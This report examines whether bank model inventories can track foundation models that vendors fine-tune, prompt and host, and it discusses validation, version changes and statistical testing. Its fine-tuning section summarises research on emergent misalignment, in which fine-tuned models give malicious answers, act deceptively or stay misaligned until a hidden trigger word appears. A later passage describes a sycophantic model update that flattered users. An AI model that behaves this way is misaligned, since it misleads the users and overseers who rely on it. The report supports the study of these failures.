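# Can model inventories cope with foundation models that others fine-tune, prompt and build into products?

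## What is a model inventory, and what does it take for granted?

A model inventory is a firm's register of the models it uses, with each model's purpose, owner, risk rating and validation status. Banks have kept such registers for years, under guidance from their supervisors, because they rely on models to decide who gets a loan, value securities, catch fraud and work out how much capital to hold. Each entry usually describes one model, names one person or unit responsible for it, and gives the date of its last independent test.

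That layout suits a model the bank built itself, but it may not suit a product in which one company trained the underlying AI, another adapted it, a cloud company runs it and the bank wrote the instructions. Whether inventories can cope with such products depends on what firms want from them and on the assumptions behind the usual entry about what it describes.

### Model risk and the origin of inventories

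The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) defines a model as a quantitative method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn input data into estimates. A credit scorecard, for example, uses a formula to turn a borrower's income, debts and payment history into a probability of default. Model risk is the potential for harm from decisions based on wrong or misused model output. The Federal Reserve gives two reasons for this risk. The model may contain an error in its theory, data or code, or the bank may use a sound model for the wrong purpose. For example, a scorecard fitted to salaried borrowers can misjudge the self-employed even if its code is correct. Because misuse counts as model risk, a bank needs to know what each model is for as well as which models it has.

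The Federal Reserve issued this guidance, known as SR 11-7, with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates US national banks. Earlier publications, including an OCC bulletin of May 2000, had concentrated on validation, the testing of whether a model works. The new guidance also covered development, use and governance, and asked banks to keep an inventory of models in use, under development or recently retired. In *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, Aldridge and Krawciw (2026) place it among the supervisory responses to the financial crisis of 2007–2009. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7 in April 2026.

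Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23), its own version of the American guidance, in May 2023. It took effect a year later for banks that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. The first of its five principles covers the inventory. SS1/23 is still in force, although the American guidance no longer is. The PRA's *Appendices to LIAF01/26* (2026) changed only one paragraph of SS1/23, on the deadline for newly approved firms.

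The two regulators disagreed about what counts as a model, which matters for AI that writes text. The American wording of 2011 required the output to be quantitative. The PRA also counts qualitative output, and explained in its policy statement of May 2023 that it wanted to include recommendation systems and other machine learning whose output is not a number. A written recommendation to refuse a loan is therefore clearly model output under the PRA's definition, but a US bank could have argued in 2011 that it was not, and left the system that produced it off the inventory.

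### Who does what

The 2011 guidance also sets out a division of labour that most later rules keep. The FDIC became the third US bank regulator to adopt the text in 2017, as *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The model owner is the person or unit responsible for a model's use and performance, usually on the business side, such as the head of lending for a lending scorecard. The developer builds and documents the model. The validator, who is independent of the developers, tests whether the model works and is fit for its use. Roles on the business side can overlap. *Guideline E-23*, from Canada's bank supervisor, OSFI, allows the owner to be the developer or the user as well.

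Validation has three parts. First, the validator checks whether the model's design makes sense, which for a scorecard includes the choice of variables, the statistics and the underlying data. Second, while the bank uses the model, staff monitor whether it still works as customers and markets change. Third, they compare its output with what happened. If the scorecard predicted that 3% of a group of borrowers would default and 9% did, something is wrong. The Federal Reserve asked for a review of each model at least once a year, while the PRA lets the frequency depend on the model's importance and complexity.

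The principle behind all this is what regulators call "effective challenge", critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limits and get it changed. According to the Federal Reserve, it depends on incentives, competence and influence. A validator has the wrong incentives if their bonus depends on the launch date, and no influence if the head of lending can safely ignore them. The list doesn't include access to the model, which the regulators covered separately when they discussed models that banks buy from vendors.

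### What an entry holds, and what it is for

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2021), a booklet for bank examiners that the OCC withdrew in 2026, gives the most detailed list of fields. The list has 23 items, from the model's identifier and version to exceptions from policy. The core fields are name, purpose, owner, developer, risk tier, last validation and limits of use. The risk tier is a rating that sets how closely and how often validators review the model. The PRA wants it to reflect a model's materiality (how much money or how many customers it affects, and how much a decision depends on it) and its complexity.

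Banks do not fill in these columns for their own sake. Taken together, the American and British documents give an inventory four tasks:

1. Finding where a model is used. The entry gives the model's purpose, the products it serves and its actual use, and a firm-wide inventory brings together what separate business lines know.
2. Naming who answers for it. The PRA expects every model to have a documented owner, who must also keep the entry accurate and up to date.
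3. Prompting a review when it changes. In the OCC's scheme, a material change to a model calls for validation, and the bank enters that work under planned validation activities.
4. Showing which uses depend on the same thing. The PRA wants a firm-wide inventory to reveal direct and indirect dependencies between models, because several models that share data, assumptions or methods can fail together.

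These tasks are a better test of an inventory than its number of fields. A bank could complete all 23 of the OCC's items and still be unable to find every product that depends on a faulty component.

### Four assumptions behind the usual entry

For a scorecard, one row does all four tasks reasonably well because the model has a clear boundary, it stays the same between reviews, one owner controls it, and a validator can examine it. These conditions are built into the format of the entry, although no regulator wrote them down as requirements for having an inventory. People have begun to spell them out only since AI systems started to make them harder to meet.

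A model inventory assumes that people can tell where a model begins and ends. The 2011 guidance divides a model into input, processing and reporting components, which are easy to identify in a scorecard. It also requires a separate entry for any variation that needs its own validation, with a cross-reference to related variations. This rule is sensible, but it depends on someone noticing that a variation exists and judging whether it differs enough to need separate validation.

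A model inventory also takes for granted that a model stays the same. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, argue that conventional model risk management assumes a "stable identity" between reviews, meaning that the weights, the form of the inputs and the kind of output don't change until somebody in the bank makes a recorded change. Aldridge and Krawciw likewise find a largely implicit assumption that a validated model gives stable, auditable outputs from one review to the next. Both pairs are proposing replacements for the current approach, so they have some reason to present it as rigid. Regulators did consider change. The PRA, for instance, wants banks to monitor models that recalibrate themselves, since many small adjustments can add up to a large, untested one. A bank that sets up such a model can log each adjustment, but it has no such log for changes made inside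 another company.

Whether one owner can control a model depends partly on how the bank is organised and partly on the model itself. The PRA makes owners accountable for monitoring performance, assigning the right tier and giving validators what they need. An owner can do this if she hears about changes and can order or stop them. In 2011 the regulators already asked banks to list other models among a model's components, so Narayanan and Nagaraj slightly overstate when they write that the guidance dates from a time when each model had one owner and could not call on other models. But those other models normally had owners in the same bank.

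Regulators accepted that banks could not inspect the inner workings of every model they bought. For vendor models, the 2011 guidance tells banks to obtain evidence from the vendor about design, data, testing and limitations. Where the bank cannot see the code, it relies more on sensitivity analysis (changing the inputs and watching the output) and on comparison with other models. The PRA adds that vendors have no obligation to disclose proprietary information, and accepts documentation good enough for the bank to validate its own use. These substitutes are workable, and they suit a supply chain with one link, where the vendor built the model it sells and can answer questions about it.

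The PRA's 2022 consultation included a question on AI and machine learning, and the 11 respondents who answered it broadly agreed that the principles were sufficient. Some warned that AI models may change often and that a single AI system can span several departments. The responses don't show how well the principles suit a product that several companies assembled around a general-purpose model.

### Base models and what firms build around them

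A base model, or foundation model, is a general-purpose model that others adapt or build on. The best-known ones generate text, and the same model can summarise a contract, write computer code or answer a customer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of US dollars. Few banks would spend that much to summarise loan applications, so they buy or build on models that others have developed.

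A base model is a neural network, a large web of simple processing units. Its weights are the strengths of the connections between the units, and training adjusts them until the model does its task well. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new data, which changes its weights. A firm that fine-tunes a base model on old loan files gets a different model, but most of that model's abilities come from the original.

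A firm can also change what a system does without changing the model's weights. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the software places before each user's request. With retrieval, the software searches a collection of documents and adds relevant passages to the request, so that the model can use text that was not in its training data. Tools are functions that the model can call, such as a calculator or a look-up in a credit register. These, together with any filters on inputs and outputs, make up the wrapper, which is the software around a model. An agent is a system that uses a model and tools to carry out a task with limited human oversight, often choosing its own steps.

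Base models reach other firms in two main ways. Some developers release open weights, which anyone can download, run and fine-tune. The developer cannot recall a copy once it is out. Others offer access through an API, an interface that lets a customer's software send requests to a model on someone else's computers and receive the answers. The difference matters for an inventory because a downloaded copy stays the same until the firm that holds it changes something, while a supplier can change a hosted model at any time, even without telling anyone (an unannounced update).

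Narayanan and Nagaraj conclude that the weights alone no longer define the "model" in such a system. The system's output also depends on the documents, the tools, the software that connects them, and chance. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it can answer the same request in two different ways, whereas a scorecard always gives the same applicant the same score.

### One loan assistant, one row

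Suppose a bank licenses an AI assistant for its loan officers that reads each personal loan application, summarises it and recommends a decision. The vendor built the assistant by fine-tuning another firm's base model. A cloud company hosts the fine-tuned model, and the bank accesses it through an API. The bank added instructions on what a summary must contain and when to refer a case to a senior colleague. It also connected its lending policy, so that the software retrieves the relevant rules for each application.

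The bank's inventory might describe all this as follows.

| Name | Purpose | Owner | Developer | Risk tier | Last validation | Limits of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan assistant | Summarises personal-loan applications and recommends a decision | Head of personal lending | The vendor | High | March 2026, fit for use | Personal loans only; a loan officer makes the decision |

The row is accurate, and is roughly what the bank would have written for a scorecard from the same vendor. But it leaves out much of what determines the assistant's behaviour, and other parties control most of what is left out.

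| What the row leaves out | Who can change it |
|---|---|
| The base model and its version | The base model's developer |
| The fine-tuned weights and the data used for fine-tuning | The vendor |
| The vendor's own system prompt and filters | The vendor |
| The hosting set-up and serving software | The cloud company |
| The bank's added instructions | The bank's lending team |
| The lending policy that the software retrieves | The bank's credit policy team |
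| Other products in the bank that use the same base model | Any department that buys one |

Suppose that in June the vendor moves the assistant to a newer version of the base model. The row still gives March as the date of the last validation, and the verdict is still "fit for use", although the validator tested the older version. Narayanan and Nagaraj point out that a supplier's update can make a validation out of date without the bank's own change process registering anything. Aldridge and Krawciw describe a hypothetical hedge fund with the same problem. It trades on signals from a language model licensed from another company, and an upgrade at that company could shift the fund's returns without setting off any alarm, because no part of the system is broken.

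The inventory can also miss changes made inside the bank. If the lending team rewrites its instructions so that the assistant also flags gaps in an applicant's employment history, the assistant has a new function. But nobody will update the purpose column unless someone thinks of the instructions as part of the model. The head of personal lending, who is listed as the owner, can order or reverse that change, but she has no similar control over the base model and may not know which one it is.

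Suppose the bank buys two more products from two other vendors, a chatbot for complaints and a tool that sorts fraud alerts, and both use the same base model as the loan assistant. The inventory gains two rows with two different names in the developer column. If the base model turns out to have a serious flaw, searching the inventory for its name finds nothing. Even the OCC's long list might not help, because its dependency field records whether one model's output feeds another model, and these three products share a base model but do not feed one another.

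The bank could fix some of this fairly easily by adding columns to its inventory. It wrote its own instructions and lending policy, so it can number the versions and require a review when they change. The 2011 guidance already suggests a column for underlying components, where a base model would fit. Narayanan and Nagaraj think extra columns would not be enough, because people would still update them at periodic reviews while the system changed in between. They tested their alternative on a simulated inventory of 17 agents, so their case against extra columns is an argument about how banks work rather than a finding from a real bank. A more basic problem is that the bank needs the vendor to tell it the base model's version, and to tell it again after every change.

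## When does an adapted or updated model become a different model?

People who rely on the inventory assume that the loan assistant still behaves as it did when the validator passed it in March. Since 2023 researchers have tested this assumption, usually by changing one thing about a model and measuring what else changed. A firm will almost certainly notice a change it makes to the weights itself, but it can easily miss one in a supplier's serving software. The most visible changes don't always have the largest effects.

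### Fine-tuning the whole model

Fine-tuning is visible because someone has to collect data, run a training job and store the new weights. Everyone expects the fine-tuned model to behave differently on the task it was trained for. A bank also needs to know whether earlier test results still hold for everything else.

Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found that further training on ordinary, harmless datasets could weaken those refusals, though less than training on harmful datasets.

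The best-known experiment since then appears in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), first released as a preprint in February 2025. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks, where each answer contained a security hole and no comment about it. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also began to give malicious answers to ordinary questions unrelated to code, for example that AI should enslave humans, an effect the researchers call emergent misalignment. On a set of selected questions, the share of such answers rose from 0% to 20%, and it reached about 50% with the newer GPT-4.1.

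The control experiments matter most for an inventory. Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user in the training examples had explicitly asked for it, say for teaching. So a validator could not have predicted the result just from knowing that the model had been fine-tuned, or from reading the code alone.

The 20% figure probably overstates how often this happens. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the original team chose its eight main questions after seeing which ones gave interesting answers. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. A bank would also be unlikely to train a model on insecure code. In an experiment more relevant to banks, reported in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B,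 an open-weight model from Meta, on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%.

### Small adapters

Most firms that fine-tune a model don't retrain all its weights. With LoRA (low-rank adaptation), they freeze the original weights and train a small set of extra ones, called an adapter. The software loads the adapter alongside the base model. An adapter is easier to overlook than a new model because the base model's file and name stay the same and several adapters can share one base.

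Small adapters can have large effects. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compares two OpenAI models that had all their weights fine-tuned and two of Alibaba's Qwen models that were fine-tuned using adapters. Alignment scores fell in all four models after training on insecure code.

Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. Schreiber and Goldstein trained adapters on 12 open models and found consistent emergent misalignment in only two, both with more than 200 billion weights. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, crossed eight open models with 13 training datasets and found no clear relationship between the effect and model size. Their most affected model had 14 billion weights, although it also lost some general ability, which may account for part of its score. Another, Qwen3.8-27B, hardly changed, perhaps because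 its unusual design leaves the adapter less to act on. Differences in training data may help explain why the two studies' results differ. Schreiber and Goldstein relied mainly on insecure code, which produced no misaligned answers to the original eight questions in the newer study, while other datasets, including one of incorrect financial advice, did.

The most awkward result for a validator is that chance can affect whether a model becomes misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein trained each model twice on the same data with the same settings, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the order of examples and other arbitrary choices. Three of the 12 models became significantly misaligned on one seed and not on the other. A validator therefore could not have predicted how the finished model would behave from a complete record of the base model, data and training recipe. Schreiber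 and Goldstein also found that stopping training early avoided the problem in five of the seven affected runs, while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. Betley and colleagues had concluded from a Qwen model that early stopping was not a reliable solution.

Some of the effect may come from accidental features of the data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the length of the answers explained most of an apparent cure, in which a few good examples seemed to fix a misaligned model almost at once. Fine-tuning on harmless data also doesn't always do damage. When Domingues and colleagues trained control models on the same prompts with good answers, the models showed almost no shift. According to *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), such training can make a model look safer or less safe depending on the benchmark. Training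 on yes-or-no answers can also leave a model unable to write coherent text, which makes ordinary safety tests hard to interpret. A vendor who trains an assistant on approve-or-decline decisions should expect this problem.

A bank can conclude from these findings that the base model's test results are weak evidence about its fine-tuned model, and that it has to test each finished version. The findings don't establish that the fine-tuned model is dangerous. The bank also needs more than one overall score. Domingues and colleagues found that 68% of pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the original eight questions differed substantially on at least one of eight specific behaviours, most often deception.

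### New instructions and new documents

A lending manager can rewrite the loan assistant's system prompt in an afternoon, but research on the effects of such changes is less settled than research on fine-tuning. *Prompt Governance?* (2026), a review of research on system prompts, describes many studies in which good instructions improved performance on a particular task and some in which they made no measurable difference.

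However, even a trivial edit to the prompt has some effect. Many suppliers insert the current date into the system prompt without showing it to the customer. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) ran nine open models on standard tests with every date in 2024 and everything else fixed. Accuracy differed between the best and worst dates by up to 6 percentage points on multiple-choice questions, none of which depended on the date, and by up to 14 on school mathematics problems.

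Those gaps are between the extremes of a whole year, so they are larger than what a bank would see from one day to the next. The typical spread for one small Llama model was 0.78% of its accuracy, or about half a percentage point for a model that gets 65% of the questions right. Six wordings of the system prompt produced the same spread. No date was reliably better than another, so choosing a particular date would not remove this noise.

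Giving a model retrieved documents can make its answers less safe. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (2025) reports a test of 11 models on harmful requests, with and without documents from English Wikipedia. With the documents, eight of the models behaved markedly differently and gave many more unsafe answers, including models that had refused nearly every harmful request without them. To separate the effect of harmful information in the documents from other causes, Indira Saravanan (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, gave five open models either no document, one with the answer, a related one without the answer, or a random harmless one. For some models, even harmless documents led to unsafe answers.

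Loan officers are unlikely to ask how to make a bomb, so these particular failures may never occur at the bank. But the bank still can't assume that results from testing the model alone will hold when the model is given documents. If the bank validated the assistant in March with the old lending policy, it should repeat at least some of the tests after rewriting the policy.

### New versions behind the same name

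*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) made changes to hosted models a familiar worry by comparing the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime from composite numbers fell from 84% to 51%, partly because the June version was less responsive to prompts to reason step by step. The older GPT-3.5 got much better at the same task over the same months, so an update can help one product and harm another.

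Chen and colleagues compared versions that OpenAI had openly distinguished, but detecting a change that a supplier hasn't announced requires a different kind of test. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a statistical one. The tester sends the same prompts to a trusted copy of the model and to the supplier's API, several times each because the answers vary. A program then counts how many characters match, position by position, between pairs of answers. If answers from the same source match more closely than answers from different sources, by more than chance would explain, the two sources are not serving the same thing.

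In simulations with about ten answers per prompt, the test caught a typical alteration 77% of the time. Gao and colleagues then applied it to 31 endpoints (addresses where a company serves a particular model) at which nine companies offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published, some by as much as a different model would have. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Liang co-founded Together AI, which was one of the nine companies and passed every test, but the team disclosed the connection in the paper and didn't share results with any supplier before publication.

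A bank that uses a closed model has no trusted copy, because nobody outside the developer has one. The bank can compare the API's current answers only with its earlier ones, which shows changes since then but not whether the bank got the right model to begin with.

Cheaper methods now make continuous monitoring possible. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities each model assigned to its possible next words. These fluctuate a little, so the team looked for lasting shifts in their averages. It found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, where customers might have expected the most stability. The team found none at 19 endpoints run by OpenAI, but it found one in OpenAI's GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure cloud. When the team asked several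 suppliers about the changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details, though one of those two said it makes changes regularly.

Only 23% of the endpoints on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for such services, provide these probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, avoided the need for them by searching for prompts where two words are almost equally likely to come next. A very small change to the model breaks this tie, so a word that used to appear about half the time disappears. They checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. One occurred because Together AI had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a different model with 14 billion, according to the company's public changelog. Customers who relied on the model name in their requests would not have known about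 the switch unless they read the changelog.

Some sellers do worse than update models carelessly. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examines "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. One reseller's GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini both gave answers statistically distinct from those of the official versions. A bank is unlikely to knowingly buy from such a reseller, but it may not know where its vendor buys access.

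### Compression and serving software

A supplier can also make a model cheaper to run by quantization, which stores each weight with fewer digits. Customers are unlikely to notice, because average accuracy barely changes. In *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (2026), the largest accuracy drop for any of five models on four tests was 3.1 percentage points.

Two versions of a model can have the same average accuracy but answer many questions differently, though. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, found that compressed models "flip" answers, with similar proportions changing from right to wrong and from wrong to right. Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalency*, propose measuring the share of questions that both versions answer correctly. If both have accuracy *a*, this share can be anywhere from 2*a* − 1 (or zero, if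 that is negative) to *a*. For two versions that each score 60%, it could be as high as 60% or as low as 20%. Rababah and colleagues found that the set of correctly answered questions usually changed even when accuracy held steady. If a bank's assistant is updated between May and June, two applicants with the same file could therefore get different recommendations in those months, even though the accuracy in the validation report stays the same.

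Serving software is the least visible layer. It routes requests to machines, groups them into batches and picks each next word from the model's probabilities. When it works, its effect is small. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that batch size, numerical precision and the type of chip each affected accuracy somewhat less than the date did.

Faults in the systems that run a model can have a large effect on its answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes overlapping faults that degraded its Claude models in August and September 2025. One sent some requests for Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer documents. It affected 0.8% of requests at first, then 16% in the worst hour, after a routine change to how the company spread traffic across servers. Another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third, a bug in the software that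 compiles the model for Google's chips, sometimes made the system discard the most likely next word.

Anthropic's own evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Users noticed first, and the company took weeks to connect their complaints to the causes. In April 2026, Fortune (2026) covered another Anthropic postmortem that followed weeks of complaints, this one about its programming tool Claude Code.

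### Would pinning the version have helped?

The standard advice is version pinning, which means asking a supplier for a particular dated version of a hosted model instead of the newest one. This would have worked in the GPT-4 case of 2023, because a bank that had pinned the March version would have kept it until OpenAI withdrew it. No changes were detected on OpenAI's endpoints, which included a dated version of GPT-4o, and this also suggests that some suppliers leave pinned versions unchanged.

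Using a dated version of the model would have protected only some customers from the GPT-4o update of April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update made the version in ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI completed the rollout on 25 April and began to reverse it on the 28th. It hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the difference to be subtle. The update would most likely not have affected a bank's product that called a dated version of GPT-4o through the API. It would still have affected bank staff who used ChatGPT itself, because OpenAI moved that traffic to the new version and then back again.

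Pinning a version would not have prevented Anthropic's faults, because customers who asked for Sonnet 4 did get it, but it was served badly. The choice of host made more difference than the choice of version. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service, against 16% overall at the worst hour. Pinning also doesn't stop the hidden parts of the prompt from changing. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested a dated version of GPT-5.1 for a week in December 2025, and its accuracy on one test varied by up to 4% with the day. Repeated tests on the same day gave the same score, which suggests that the date caused the variation. Chauvin and colleagues (2025) also mention three incidents that year in which X, the social network, ran the chatbot Grok with an altered system prompt. The company blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

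Pinning the model version is worthwhile, and the inventory should record the pin, but it fixes only the weights, and only if the supplier honours it. The bank has to test the assistant to know whether it still behaves as it did in March.

### How many test prompts would a bank need?

Suppose the validator counts a summary as a failure if it leaves out a debt that appears in the application. In March the assistant failed on 1% of test applications. The validator wants to detect if a new version fails on 2%, which would double the number of incomplete summaries that loan officers see.

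The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of test prompts, *n*, for each version:

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2 \, [\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the old and new failure rates, 0.01 and 0.02. The two *z* values set how often the test may be wrong. At 5% significance the validator accepts a one-in-20 chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and *z* is 1.96. At 80% power she has a four-in-five chance of noticing the doubling if it is real, and *z* is 0.84. Then

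$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.0099 + 0.0196)}{0.01^2} \approx 2{,}300$$

The difference between the rates is squared in the denominator, so small differences between rare failures are expensive to detect.

| Old failure rate | New failure rate | Test prompts per version |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | about 280 |
| 1% | 2% | about 2,300 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | about 23,500 |

A problem can easily fall below this threshold, as Anthropic's routing fault did. In its first weeks, the fault affected 0.8% of requests. Even if all of them had failed, a failure rate of 1% would have risen only to about 1.8%, and the bank would have needed about 3,400 prompts to have the same chance of noticing the change.

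Running the prompts costs little, but someone has to grade the answers. At two minutes each, 2,300 answers take one person about 77 hours, or two working weeks. A bank with 20 such uses and two updates a year to each would need nearly two full-time graders, which a large bank can afford. With monthly updates, it would need about eleven. With updates every two weeks, a grader working on just one use would finish each test as the next version arrived.

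Two updates a year is a reasonable guess. The 2025 monitoring found 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year, and eight changes at 53 endpoints in 23 days would be about 2.4 per endpoint per year if that pace is typical. Both figures come largely from open-weight models on commercial hosts, so a bank with a pinned closed model might see fewer changes.

The validator can cut the work by running the same applications through both versions and looking only at those where the outcome changed. If the new version breaks some cases and repairs none, about 780 prompts are enough. If it repairs as many of the old failures as it can while breaking new cases, this method saves no work. The supplier doesn't need to keep the old version running if the bank saved the old answers.

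A language model can also do the grading, as in most of the experiments above, but such models make mistakes. When Schreiber and Goldstein had two models score the same 100 answers, the two sets of scores agreed only moderately. The bank would also have to add the grading model to its inventory and monitor it for changes.

### Deciding which changes count

A risk manager will reasonably object that most of these changes don't matter. If every difference made a new model, the bank would have a new one every day, because the hidden date changes daily. The detection methods can pick up a single step of fine-tuning, which makes them far more sensitive than a bank needs. A statistical difference is also a poor guide to quality. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between how far apart two endpoints' answers were and how much their accuracy on programming tasks differed.

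The objection is right, and it is also a reason to stop using the version name to decide when to review, since a model can change a lot without being renamed and may be renamed without any relevant change. Measuring the effort put into a modification doesn't solve this either. The EU's guidelines use the amount of computing as a rough threshold for when a modified model counts as new, but Betley and colleagues needed only 6,000 training examples to change GPT-4o's answers to questions far outside the training task.

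The OCC's scheme already called for validation after a "material" change, and a firm could define "material" by measured behaviour in each use case. It would pick the failures that matter for that use, write down limits for them before seeing any results, and run a fixed set of its own cases through the whole product, with the real instructions and documents. The definition for the loan assistant might look like this, with invented figures.

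| Measured behaviour | Result in March | Change is material at |
|---|---|---|
| Summary leaves out a debt | 1% | 2% |
| Assistant cites a lending rule that isn't in the policy | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Recommendation changes when only the applicant's name changes | 1% | 2% |
| Recommendation differs from the one saved in March | 3% on a repeat run with nothing changed | 6% |

The last row is included to catch flips, which accuracy alone would miss. Its March figure comes from rerunning the unchanged assistant on several days, so that the bank knows how much variation is normal before it blames the supplier. About 2,300 test applications would be enough for any one of these rows. But a firm that measures eight behaviours at 5% significance has about a one-in-three chance of at least one false alarm per update if the measures are independent. After correcting for that, detecting a doubling from 1%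 to 2% takes about 3,800 applications.

The bank doesn't need to run the full set every week. It can use a cheap daily check to detect changes, then run the more expensive full set to find out whether a change matters. Hourly monitoring by the 2025 method costs about 14 cents a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices. The bank should also run the full set when a supplier announces an update, when its own staff edit the instructions or the lending policy, and at fixed intervals in case the cheap check misses something.

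A serious weakness of this approach is that people must choose in advance which behaviours to test. OpenAI's test results before the April 2025 update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, and it released the update. Betley and colleagues also trained models that gave misaligned answers only when a particular word appeared in the user's message. A test set without that word would not have revealed the misalignment.

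Some changes should therefore count as material regardless of test results. New fine-tuning should count because its side effects are unpredictable, and a new tool or purpose should count because the old test cases don't cover it. The bank controls its own tools and purposes, but it will usually learn about new fine-tuning only if the vendor mentions it. The daily check may also be unavailable for a finished product, because it needs direct access to the model. The loan assistant, for example, adds the vendor's instructions around everything the bank sends.

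## Can a deployer tell which base model a product runs on?

The bank can name the base model in the loan assistant's entry only if somebody at the bank knows what it is. The vendor may have told them, or they may find it in public records about models. Otherwise, they can compare the assistant's answers with those of models they already know. Each method works for some products, but often identifies only the family, such as GPT or Llama, and not the version that the validator needs.

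### What suppliers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of base models on 100 kinds of information about their flagship model, from training data to security incidents. Seven developers submitted a report, and the researchers gathered public information on the other six. Two people scored each item separately and agreed 89% of the time.

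The average score was 41 out of 100. IBM got 95, while Midjourney and xAI each got 14. The average a year earlier was 58, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the team replaced more than half of the items and kept only nine unchanged.

A few of the items matter more to an inventory than the total does. Seven of the 13 developers disclosed which other models their own depend on: AI21 Labs, Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, IBM, Meta and Writer. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI did not. All 13 published a change log, but six published no rules for numbering and retiring versions. Customers of those six can see that something changed but may not know which version they are using.

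These scores cover what developers tell the public, and a large customer may learn more under contract. One company declined to take part because it considered this kind of transparency inappropriate for firms that sell to businesses. That is a weak excuse, since the three highest scorers (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) all focus on business customers.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers finished products. For each of 30 prominent agents, 13 of them for business workflows, the researchers filled in 45 fields from public sources. They also asked the companies for corrections, but only four gave substantive comments. Nearly all the agents relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Of the 240 fields on safety, 135 were empty, including 69 of the 104 for business agents.

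Some platforms let the customer choose among several suppliers' models, so the customer knows which one the product runs on. HubSpot's Breeze, which companies use to build sales and support agents, supports only OpenAI's models and selects one automatically. A bank that used Breeze could record OpenAI as the developer, but perhaps not which model had handled a particular task. Staufer and colleagues point out that a business deploying such an agent can't inspect how the underlying model behaves.

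The bank can still infer something about shared dependencies from the reliance on three families. Suppose three vendors each chose one of the three families independently and with equal probability. All three choices would differ in only 6 of 27 combinations, or 22% of the time, and less often if one family was more popular. So there is at least a 78% chance that two of the bank's three products share a family, and the bank can plan for that before it knows which two. However, Staufer and colleagues left out specialised products such as a loan assistant, and the vendors of those products may choose differently.

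### What public records show

A vendor can download an open-weight model from Hugging Face, the largest public platform for sharing models. People who upload a model there can add a tag naming its parent, the model they adapted. Anyone can trace a model's lineage by following these tags. Uploaders can also write a model card describing the model's uses, training and limits.

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, assembled the records of all 1.86 million models on the platform into family trees. One tree, starting from IBM's Granite 3.1, contains 147 models over five generations. The deepest trees have nearly 40 generations, but they are unusual. The team counted 191,072 links between a model and its fine-tuned child. Its other counts imply that about 21% of those children also have a recorded grandparent, and about 6% a great-grandparent.

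*We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) reports that under 30% of models on the platform have a recorded parent. Some of the others have no parent because their developers trained them from scratch. But the records don't distinguish these from undocumented copies, so it is unclear how many parents are missing.

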